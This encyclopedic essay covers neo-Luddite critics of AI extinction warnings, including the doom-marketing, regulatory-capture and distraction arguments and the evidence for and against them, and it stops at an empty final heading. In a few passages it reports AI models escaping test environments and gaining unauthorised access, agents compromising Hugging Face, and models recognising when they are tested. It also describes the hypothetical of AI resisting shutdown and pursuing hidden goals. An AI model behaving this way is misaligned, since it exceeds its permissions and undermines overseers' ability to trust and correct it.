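# Neo-Luddite critics on AI extinction risk, and their common ground with AI ethics

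## The Luddite revival and the warnings of extinction by AI

The Luddite revival is a present-day movement of writers and activists who take the English machine-breakers of the 1810s as a model for contesting who controls technology. Three of its writers, the journalist Brian Merchant, the social scientist Jathan Sadowski and the critic Edward Ongweso Jr, often write about artificial intelligence (AI). They argue that politics should not be guided by the claim that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In their view, such warnings advertise the companies that issue them and draw attention away from labour, surveillance and concentrated power. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru largely share this view. Their opponents mostly come from AI safety, a research field and movement that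 aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Critics often call these opponents doomers, an informal and usually hostile name for people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction.

### What the Luddites fought over

The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke into workshops and factories and destroyed machinery, first around Nottingham in 1811 and then more widely, until about 1816. Merchant described their grievance to Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy* (2026). Stocking-makers had long worked at home or in small shops, where they set their own hours and often modified their machines. A good stocking came off the frame in one piece. Then employers brought in the wide frame, which quickly made pieces of cloth to be stitched into stockings, but the seams soon gave way.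 The wide frame was a cruder version of a machine the trade already knew, but people without the legally required seven-year apprenticeship could run it, so employers could pay less, charge less and force out the craftsmen.

The workers first asked Parliament to enforce the existing rules on apprenticeship and quality, set a minimum wage and stop employers paying in goods instead of money. There were also proposals to tax machine-made cloth and spend part of the proceeds on supporting workers. Parliament turned them down and repealed the old rules. Collective bargaining was illegal, and a wartime embargo had closed the American market. So the workers sent employers threatening letters and broke machines with hammers, under the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice said to have smashed his master's frame. Kevin Binfield, who edited a collection of Luddite writings, told NPR for *Get with the times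 — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (2026) that there is no evidence Ludd existed. The government sent in the army and made machine-breaking a capital crime.

The revival depends on an interpretation of this history in which the workers objected to how employers used machines, not to machinery itself. Sadowski set out the evidence in a 2021 Monash Lens article, *I’m a Luddite. You should be one, too*. Where several owners kept machines in one factory, the workers smashed only those belonging to owners who paid badly or drove the pace of work. They also attacked the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine that the trade had used for more than a century. If they had simply feared new machines, they would have attacked it much sooner and had little reason to distinguish between owners.

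Merchant blames prosecutors and factory owners for turning "Luddite" into an insult, although the word came to mean an enemy of new technology in general only in the late 1940s. People still use it as an insult. NPR quoted David Friedberg, a technology investor who advises the White House, dismissing the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Some less hostile critics think the revival has gone too far. Discourse Magazine warned that the revival's writers put too much weight on a "usable past", joining the struggles of two centuries into a single story of resistance. Merchant concedes a little of this. When Bateman compared the Napoleonic Wars with today's rivalry with China, Merchant replied that the comparison partly fails, since no other country was racing England to build the first factories.

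### Merchant, Sadowski and Ongweso

Merchant, formerly of the Los Angeles Times, published *Blood in the Machine*, a history of the Luddites, in 2023 and writes a newsletter of the same name. He has heard from hundreds of workers for its series "AI Killed My Job," though he admits they are a somewhat self-selecting group. "Luddism is about questioning who machinery serves," he told the editor Nathan J. Robinson, in an answer quoted in Pixel Envy's *On Being a Luddite*. Introducing the same interview in Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), Robinson said the Luddites were disputing who benefits from new technologies and who decides which ones to adopt.

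In keeping with this definition, Merchant holds that in two hundred years of automation, what management can do with a machine has usually mattered more than how powerful it is. He told Bateman about translators whose work has shrunk to checking machine output, which gives their employers a reason to pay them less, and about managers who can use the mere presence of AI to discourage workers from organising or asking for a raise. Employers can do all of this whether the machine is mediocre or excellent. Merchant therefore gives little weight to forecasts of what AI will be able to do in five years, on which the extinction argument depends.

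Sadowski, a senior lecturer at Monash University in Australia, is the most theoretical of the three. In *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), he wants readers to have both the mechanic's understanding of how the machinery of capitalism fits together and the Luddite's knowledge of whom it serves and when people should take it apart, whether to rebuild it or to destroy it for good. His approach is openly Marxist. Forelle (2026), reviewing the book in *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, highlights his argument that nearly all the promises of automated systems depend on the exploitation of human workers behind the scenes. Sadowski comes closest to the subject of extinction in the last chapter, where he treats visions of the future as a commodity that large companies sell and use to shape the world to their advantage. Forelle admires the book but thinks it generalises broadly and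 follows Marxist theory without considering that theory's weaknesses.

A reviewer for Red Pepper, a British left-wing magazine, called Sadowski's position a "politics of refusal" and feared that it was too individual and too abstract to bring about change. Refusal is certainly part of the revival. In a conversation published by the University of Minnesota Press, Merchant counted refusing a technology as part of the Luddite legacy. But the objection doesn't fit Sadowski's earlier essay well. He called there for competition law to break up the big technology companies and for public institutions to manage data as a collective good, neither of which an individual can do alone.

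Ongweso calls himself an "evangelical Luddite". His newsletter, *The Tech Bubble*, is mainly about the political and economic conditions under which people finance, build and deploy technology. One series of essays covers AI as a tool of social control and labour discipline, its ties to a resurgent eugenics, and the likeness between AI hype and the medieval Church's trade in indulgences. The demand that no technology go unquestioned is plainest in *This Machine Kills*, the podcast he has hosted with Sadowski. In the notes to an episode on Luddism, Sadowski and Ongweso compare Luddism to the method of Marie Kondo, the Japanese tidying consultant. They would ask whether each technology contributes to human well-being or social welfare, and take apart and throw away any that does not. This test is wider than Merchant's question about exploitation, which a useless machine could still pass.

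The three are part of a wider Luddite revival. NPR reported in June 2026 on Luddite clubs at American colleges, whose members shun smartphones, and on anonymous activists in New York who were running a "Summer of Ludd" without social media. The reading of Luddite history has spread further than the activism. The Brookings Institution, a centrist think tank in Washington, published *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary that describes the machine-breakers as people worried about the consolidation of control.

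### The extinction argument and two waves of warnings

The case for taking extinction seriously starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a system until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may come out of training with goals that nobody intended and that tests fail to reveal. While the system is weaker than its makers, they can notice and correct this. The worry concerns systems more capable than people, above all those good enough at AI research to improve themselves. Such a system would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it. Humanity could then die out simply because human survival was not among the system's aims. Every step of this argument is open to dispute, but none requires the system to be conscious or malicious.

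Warnings of this kind reached the general public in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The leading laboratories carried on. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, left Google to speak freely about the risks. At the end of that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, issued by the Center for AI Safety, which called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the letter, the statement did not ask companies to stop anything. Much of the critics' suspicion begins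 with this weaker request coming from the people building the systems.

The second wave began on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and he called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) distinguishes Coxon's argument from the summaries of it. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. In his account, researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster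 if they stop.

Colleagues who were staying at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing advanced systems, wrote that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements and took them seriously, while granting that warnings so vague are impossible to validate. Hubinger's figure is a well-placed researcher's personal judgement, and nobody has a method for checking it.

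Some of the evidence was more ordinary. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026) recalled in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Coxon told Axios that models now know when people are testing them and think about it. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. That bears directly on the step in the argument about hidden goals, but much more would be needed to show that AI threatens extinction.

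Coxon also anticipated the charge of hype, writing in his post, "This is not a marketing stunt". According to *Scoop* (2026), he told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Critics still accused the companies of hype. Merchant, who also replied to Coxon, calls the practice doom marketing, meaning that companies talk about catastrophe to convey how powerful a product is.

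Within days Coxon's post had more than 100 million views. A very similar resignation post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, doubts that the argument had improved in the meantime and points instead to the public's mood. Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, had become a majority position in early 2026, and in one survey 77% of respondents worried about the price of electricity. He also notes that beliefs can spread because people keep hearing them, true or not, so the size of the audience is no evidence of the size of the risk. Lichtenberg shows only that the post's success coincided with this public mood. But if he is right, a warning about the end of humanity reached its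 audience partly because people were angry about power bills and land, a grievance much closer to the Luddites' than to Coxon's.

### One label for two quarrels

In February 2024, a Guardian feature by Tom Lamont applied the label "neo-luddites" to both Merchant's kind of Luddite and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The pairing is understandable, since both want to stop machines that powerful companies want to build. A month earlier, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky had proposed a similar connection in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2024). He argued that regulation alone would not be enough and that neo-Luddism and redistribution could supply the vocabulary for dealing with AI's threats, including an AI-induced apocalypse.

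Unlike the Luddites, Yudkowsky began by trying to build AI and once looked forward to people living alongside superintelligence, as The Spectator recounted in an article on him and his co-author Nate Soares. He now fears a single future event that nobody survives, whereas the harms Merchant lists have already happened to particular people, such as illustrators who have lost commissions and translators who are paid less. When Bateman pressed him on the dangers of Chinese AI, Merchant answered that he worried far more about militaries that already use AI to pick targets, because the person who presses the button feels less responsible for the death.

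Yudkowsky and the Luddites also blame different things. For Yudkowsky, the danger lies in the system, and its owner's character makes little difference. A workers' co-operative that built a superintelligence would endanger everyone just as Anthropic would. The Luddites blame the owner. Coxon's position is between the two. He fears the machine but accuses the companies, and Stanciuc reports his view that private companies should not be making this decision alone, which is close to the Luddite question of who decides. He also shares Merchant's suspicion of the China argument. Coxon told Axios that a sometimes "excessive paranoia" about China helps to justify pressing ahead, and Merchant told Bateman that he considers the argument at least nine-tenths specious.

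The two camps differ most in their remedies. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, and in 2023 he wrote that governments should be ready to enforce one by bombing data centres. Such a halt would still let managers use today's systems. Merchant wants workers to have a democratic say over how technology enters their workplaces, which would not stop a superintelligence unless the workers voted against building it. Even so, the two camps can support the same law. In June 2026 New York moved closer to a pause on new data centres, which someone could favour to keep electricity bills down or to reduce the risk of human extinction.

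## The claim that extinction warnings advertise AI

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. It means criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as frightening. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Meta's "mind-control ray". Doctorow is referring to Meta's overblown claim that it can make people buy things, which brings in money from investors and which critics repeat when they warn the public about this power.

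Criti-hype in this sense is a fault of critics, who have nothing to sell, while doom marketing, Merchant's term, is a practice of companies. Writers often conflate the two. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode about Vinsel's essay, describes technological doom as what people tell you "when they're selling something". But the two accusations require different evidence. To show that a claim is criti-hype, one must show that it is inflated, and the critic's motives hardly matter. A warning could be entirely true and still be doom marketing, but it must help the company.

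### Merchant's argument from fear to sales

Merchant made the case in *Afraid of AI?*, a Los Angeles Times column published in March 2023, the same week as the open letter asking for a pause. Senator Chris Murphy had announced that ChatGPT "taught itself to do advanced chemistry", and Merchant pointed out that this was false. Unlike Murphy, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had a chatbot to sell, and he was telling the public that he was "a little bit scared" of it. Merchant asked why an executive would keep saying this, and answered that a fearsome reputation doesn't drive customers away from a company selling automation, because it is selling power.

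The usual objection is that no other industry behaves like this. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. Newport uses the comparison to argue that the AI companies' warnings are absurd, but it also shows why such warnings might work as advertising for them and not for Ford. Nobody buys a truck because it can catch fire, but the abilities that might make an AI system dangerous, such as planning and writing code, are much the same ones that customers pay for.

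Merchant argues that fear helps OpenAI in two ways: it makes people curious enough to try the product, and it makes managers worry about falling behind if their companies don't buy it. He considered the second more important to revenue, because he doubted that $20 monthly subscriptions would ever bring in most of the money and expected OpenAI to depend on contracts with large companies. He draws the point about managers from David Noble, a historian of technology, who found that industrial automation spread in the 1970s and 1980s largely because managers expected their competitors to adopt it. Merchant writes that they bought it "regardless of the ultimate utility".

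For example, suppose two rival catalogue publishers can each buy an AI writing service for $2 million, and both managers think there is an even chance that it works. If it works and only one publisher has it, that publisher cuts its prices and gains $3 million from the customers it attracts. The other loses $6 million, because those customers had been paying the old, higher prices. If both have it, they compete away the savings and neither gains. A manager who expects the rival to stay out won't buy, since an even chance of $3 million is worth only $1.5 million. A manager who expects the rival to buy faces an average loss of $3 million, and will pay $2 million to avoid it. The seller can therefore sell to both by persuading each manager that the other is about to buy, without proving that the service works. Both publishers then end up $2 million worse off than if neither had bought it, even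 if it does work.

The example also shows that Merchant's case is stronger against companies' forecasts about work than against their warnings of extinction. If a company forecasts that AI will do the work of copywriters, a manager at a publisher can see directly that a rival may soon be cheaper. To reach the same conclusion from a warning that AI may kill everyone, the manager has to infer that anything so dangerous must be powerful, and that anything so powerful must be good at writing catalogues. Much of the column's material is about jobs. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could replace 300 million of them, and a paper by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, of which Dan Greene of the University of Maryland said, "You use the new tool to tell its own fortune." The paper found that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models.

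OpenAI's conduct also made Merchant suspicious. He argued that people who truly feared their product would not attach it to a search engine that billions could use. Altman defended early release as a way for OpenAI to make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". By September 2026, there was some evidence of restraint. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development of frontier models after one of that summer's break-outs, in which its agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pausing some development is a bigger sacrifice than voicing worry in an interview, though much less than Merchant's standard would require.

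### Rules that favour the biggest companies

Another version of the charge is that extinction warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who are supposed to police it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. Critics suspect that if the public believes AI could end the world, it may agree that only a few large companies can be trusted with it. This would protect those companies from smaller rivals and from anyone who gives models away.

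People who agree on little else share this worry. In the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Neither complaint depends on anyone having exaggerated, because a capable and dangerous technology would be a better excuse for a protected market than a feeble one.

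### Seymour's restatement

Richard Seymour, a Marxist writer, revived the sales argument a week after Coxon's resignation, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", but applies it to the industry's own staff. Unlike many critics, he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. In his account, the risk serves to justify the work, on the reasoning that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will. He sees the same reasoning in the founding of OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. Someone who believes it can warn of the danger sincerely and also treat that danger as a reason to raise as much money as possible.

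Seymour also thinks that the extinction argument rests on a confusion about goals. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. When researchers say that a model "wants" to avoid being switched off, they are describing a regularity in its output, and people who make the extinction argument then treat this regularity as a cause that can produce further goals. The distinction between a regularity and a cause is real, but Seymour concedes that talking of goals may predict a model's behaviour well in the circumstances researchers have tested. A chess program has no inner life either, and it will still defend its king in positions its programmers never saw. Safety depends on whether the predictions keep holding in new circumstances, and the thermostat comparison can't settle that.

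### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls three such stories "clearly false": that the companies are hyping their products, that they are distracting the public, and that they are seeking regulatory capture. He argues that experts outside the large companies are just as worried, that company leaders issued the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

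For the first point he relies mainly on *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts, which has polled AI researchers since 2016. All the respondents had published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

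AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the method using the 2023 survey, which was larger but very similar. The project wrote to about 20,000 authors and offered to pay them. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that people already worried about extinction would have no special reason to answer. Of those invited, 2,778 (15%) took part. Each respondent received one of several wordings of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. People who said they had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. They also found that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, a finding Alexander leaves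 out.

Critics object more to the survey's questions than to how the answers were counted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to making researchers put a probability on extinction. A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarised the result with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts replied that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that misinformation is the most pressing problem and still put the chance of extinction at one in twenty. AI Impacts itself doesn't regard such figures as reliable forecasts, but Alexander doesn't need them to be accurate. He uses them to show who is worried, and many of these people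 have no AI product to sell.

The claim that academics are "just as concerned" as company researchers is harder to defend. AI Impacts found a median of at least 5% in both industry and academia, but the two medians could still differ. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in the summer of 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. One academic, writing in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), traces this caution to the "AI winters", when earlier promises had embarrassed the field. In September, insiders also volunteered figures far above the survey medians. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just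 make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These insiders chose to speak, so they may not be typical. If insiders are more worried, critics can attribute this to their interests, while doomers can argue that insiders know more.

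Alexander's second point is better supported. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, took part in a long discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race and his hope that developers could cooperate. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of a meeting where an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of laboratories. According to the account, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If that is right, Brockman, the most commercially minded person in the room, saw no commercial value in the coalition.

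Coxon, who denied that his warning was a stunt, wrote in the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and admit to more fear in private. If a company were using doom to sell its products, one would expect them to express more fear in public than in private. This is one man's testimony, but he had worked at both companies.

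### Effects on buyers, investors and regulators

The critics can accept nearly all of this and answer that they are concerned with the warnings' effects, whatever the people issuing them believe. Seymour takes this position openly. This is fair, since a sincere warning may still help a company win a contract. But it replaces the easy argument from motive with a claim about cause and effect, which needs its own evidence.

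Researchers could test whether extinction warnings attract buyers by showing managers the same description of an AI service, adding a warning for half of them, and comparing what the two groups would pay. Neither side seems to have run such an experiment. Noble's history shows that fear of rivals can sell machinery, but the managers he described had not been told that the machinery might kill them. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a study of expert predictions in which some forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. So well-informed people do sometimes infer power from caution, as Merchant supposes, but this doesn't show that the inference leads them to buy anything.

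Investors' response to extinction warnings would be easier to study, because funding rounds and share prices have dates. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) argues that hype is built into an economy led by venture capital. That would explain why companies produce hype, but the article doesn't claim that extinction warnings in particular attract investment. Doctorow describes the pitch to investors more specifically in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). AI companies promise a system that can do a worker's job, letting the employer keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. This pitch doesn't mention extinction. A commenter responding to Akash, in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, goes further and blames the AI safety community for creating the race to build advanced AI. But the commenter credits ChatGPT, which was a working product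 rather than a warning, with attracting the billions of dollars.

The record on regulators so far counts against the critics. If the warnings were winning protection for the large companies, there should be rules that burden newcomers and spare incumbents. Axios reported that the administration had largely resisted binding regulation, and that its treasury secretary said, "We can't pause." The Forecasting Research Institute records that when the government did act, in June 2026, it ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two models from Anthropic, one of the companies that warn most. Public opinion isn't moving in a direction the companies would want either. A September poll reported by Common Dreams found that more than two-thirds of American voters favoured a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause AI development until safeguards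 exist and ban superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found Americans readier to slow development than to stop it. Regulatory capture can take decades, as it did with the airlines, so the suspicion may yet prove right. But the warnings have so far worked badly as a plan for profit, which gives some support to Alexander's third point.

### Whether the claims are still inflated

"Hype" implies exaggeration. Merchant could reasonably assume exaggeration in March 2023, when a senator credited ChatGPT with chemistry it had not learned. That assumption is much weaker at the end of 2026. On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, along with a computer-checkable version (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task, in skilled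 human time, that a model completes half the time. Its November 2026 report on capabilities relevant to AI research put this at up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

The Remote Labor Index tests work closer to what managers pay for. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. A company that promised to replace its clients' freelancers outright would still be exaggerating, since the model fails on more than half the projects, but a critic who dismissed every claim of rapid progress as advertising would have been badly wrong. The academic in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*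 finds it very hard to name a task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, ceding the debate to the right. If people on the left habitually hear capability claims as sales talk, that would help explain the refusal.

Capability is only one part of the extinction argument, however. Proving a famous conjecture shows that a system can find proofs, but not that it has hidden goals or that people couldn't switch it off. Klainerman, a mathematician, cautions that recent results "do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". The evidence of 2026 therefore weakens the charge that companies invent their products' power, but leaves open how likely those products are to kill anyone. It also doesn't refute the claim that extinction warnings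 are marketing, because a true account of a product's power can still advertise it well.

### Luddite warnings about jobs

The charge of criti-hype can also be made against the Luddites. If Doctorow is right that companies raise money by promising to replace workers, anyone who warns that AI will replace workers is repeating that promise. Such a warning fits Vinsel's definition at least as well as a warning about extinction does, and perhaps better, because it repeats the claim that attracts investors. Vinsel widened his complaint in a 2024 follow-up, which the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises as arguing that critical scholars prefer to study the latest hyped technology, which is hardly in use yet, rather than the things that already hurt people.

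In his 2023 column, Merchant predicted that copywriters, coders and artists would find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued", whether or not the tools were any good. An employer can point to a cheap machine-made picture and offer an illustrator half her old fee, because she can't be sure that other clients will pay more. As with Merchant's translators, the harm doesn't depend on the tool's quality, so the warning doesn't rely on the company's claims about its product. Merchant's reports from hundreds of workers also start with people who have already lost something, as Vinsel wants critics to do.

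The defence covers only that kind of warning. A Luddite who says that AI is about to abolish most jobs has to support that claim about capability with evidence like METR's or the Remote Labor Index's, just as a doomer does. The defence also doesn't imply that the tools must stay poor. If they keep improving, employers will be able to replace the illustrator as well as underpay her, and Merchant will have less to say about how fast that happens because he prefers to watch what managers do with machines.

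## The claim that extinction talk distracts from labour, surveillance and corporate power

Even a warning that sells nothing can do harm if it crowds out other subjects. This is the distraction argument, the claim that attention to extinction by AI reduces attention to harms already occurring. In full, it runs as follows:

1. The public, the press and legislators can attend to only a few of AI's problems at a time.
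2. Talk of extinction takes up a large share of that attention.
3. Without such talk, much of that attention would go to the harms AI is already causing.
4. Therefore those harms get less scrutiny and less regulation than they otherwise would.

The argument depends on the third premise, though critics rarely state it. Warehouse workers gain nothing if a newspaper replaces a story about superintelligence with one about a new phone.

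Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes the argument without accusing anyone of lying. Whatever the executives believe, she writes, warnings of extinction offer "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown just as people of all parties were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. But the executives were joining a wave that Coxon's resignation had started, and anger about data centres may be why Coxon drew such a large audience. If so, the backlash helped produce the extinction talk, and the timing isn't evidence that the executives were trying to change the subject.

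Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, objects on moral grounds. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that some existential arguments imply that a risk isn't big enough to matter until it threatens the most privileged people. Extinction would kill low-wage workers too, but her complaint is about whose losses are enough to start a political debate. It would stand even if the extinction argument were sound.

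### What the Luddites would rather discuss

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign and time work and to discipline workers. In 2019 The Verge published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. The company's software tracked each worker's productivity there and generated warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, although supervisors could override them. Amazon dismissed about 300 people at the warehouse for low productivity in roughly a year. The software didn't need to be intelligent to do this, so people debating how capable AI will become can easily overlook it.

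Flock Safety is a good example of the surveillance problem. It sells American police forces cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, and forces can search one another's records. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Whatever his reason, a town that bought cameras to catch car thieves had not agreed to this use.

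The third concern is control by a few firms. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* traces the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft to the data and computing infrastructure they amassed, and argues that building ever bigger AI favours companies that already own such resources. Newcomers find it hard to avoid depending on these companies. Anthropic, for example, competes with Google's models, but Google and Amazon have each invested billions of dollars in it and supply much of its computing power.

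Worry about concentrated power isn't confined to the left. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Of these experts, 23.5% chose power centralisation, nearly twice the 12.5% expected from random picks. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

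Some critics link exaggeration to present harm more directly. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged armies and health services to use it before it is ready. This is plausible for boasts about AI, but less so for extinction warnings, since a hospital that believed its software might escape human control would have a reason not to install it.

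Sadowski seems to have said almost nothing about extinction. In a January 2025 interview for Tech Policy Press, *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, he complained that technology escapes even minimal public accountability. He holds that companies sell visions of the future, so he might well regard extinction as one of those visions, though this is an inference. His near-silence is at least consistent with the distraction argument, since anyone who thinks a subject gets too much attention has a reason not to write about it.

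### Whether extinction headlines reduce other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on members of the public. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

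The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is consistent with the distraction argument. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants generally thought present harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

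Some people in AI safety consider the question settled. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Her caution is right, because the experiments measured worry, which isn't scarce in the way the first premise requires. A participant can rate every danger highly, but an editor has only one front page and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the finding counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional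 agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The second premise was also doubtful when the experiments took place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout the publicity of 2023 and after. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. So few people looked up extinction that it can hardly have been monopolising the public's attention. That may have changed in September 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments since.

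### Legislators and funders

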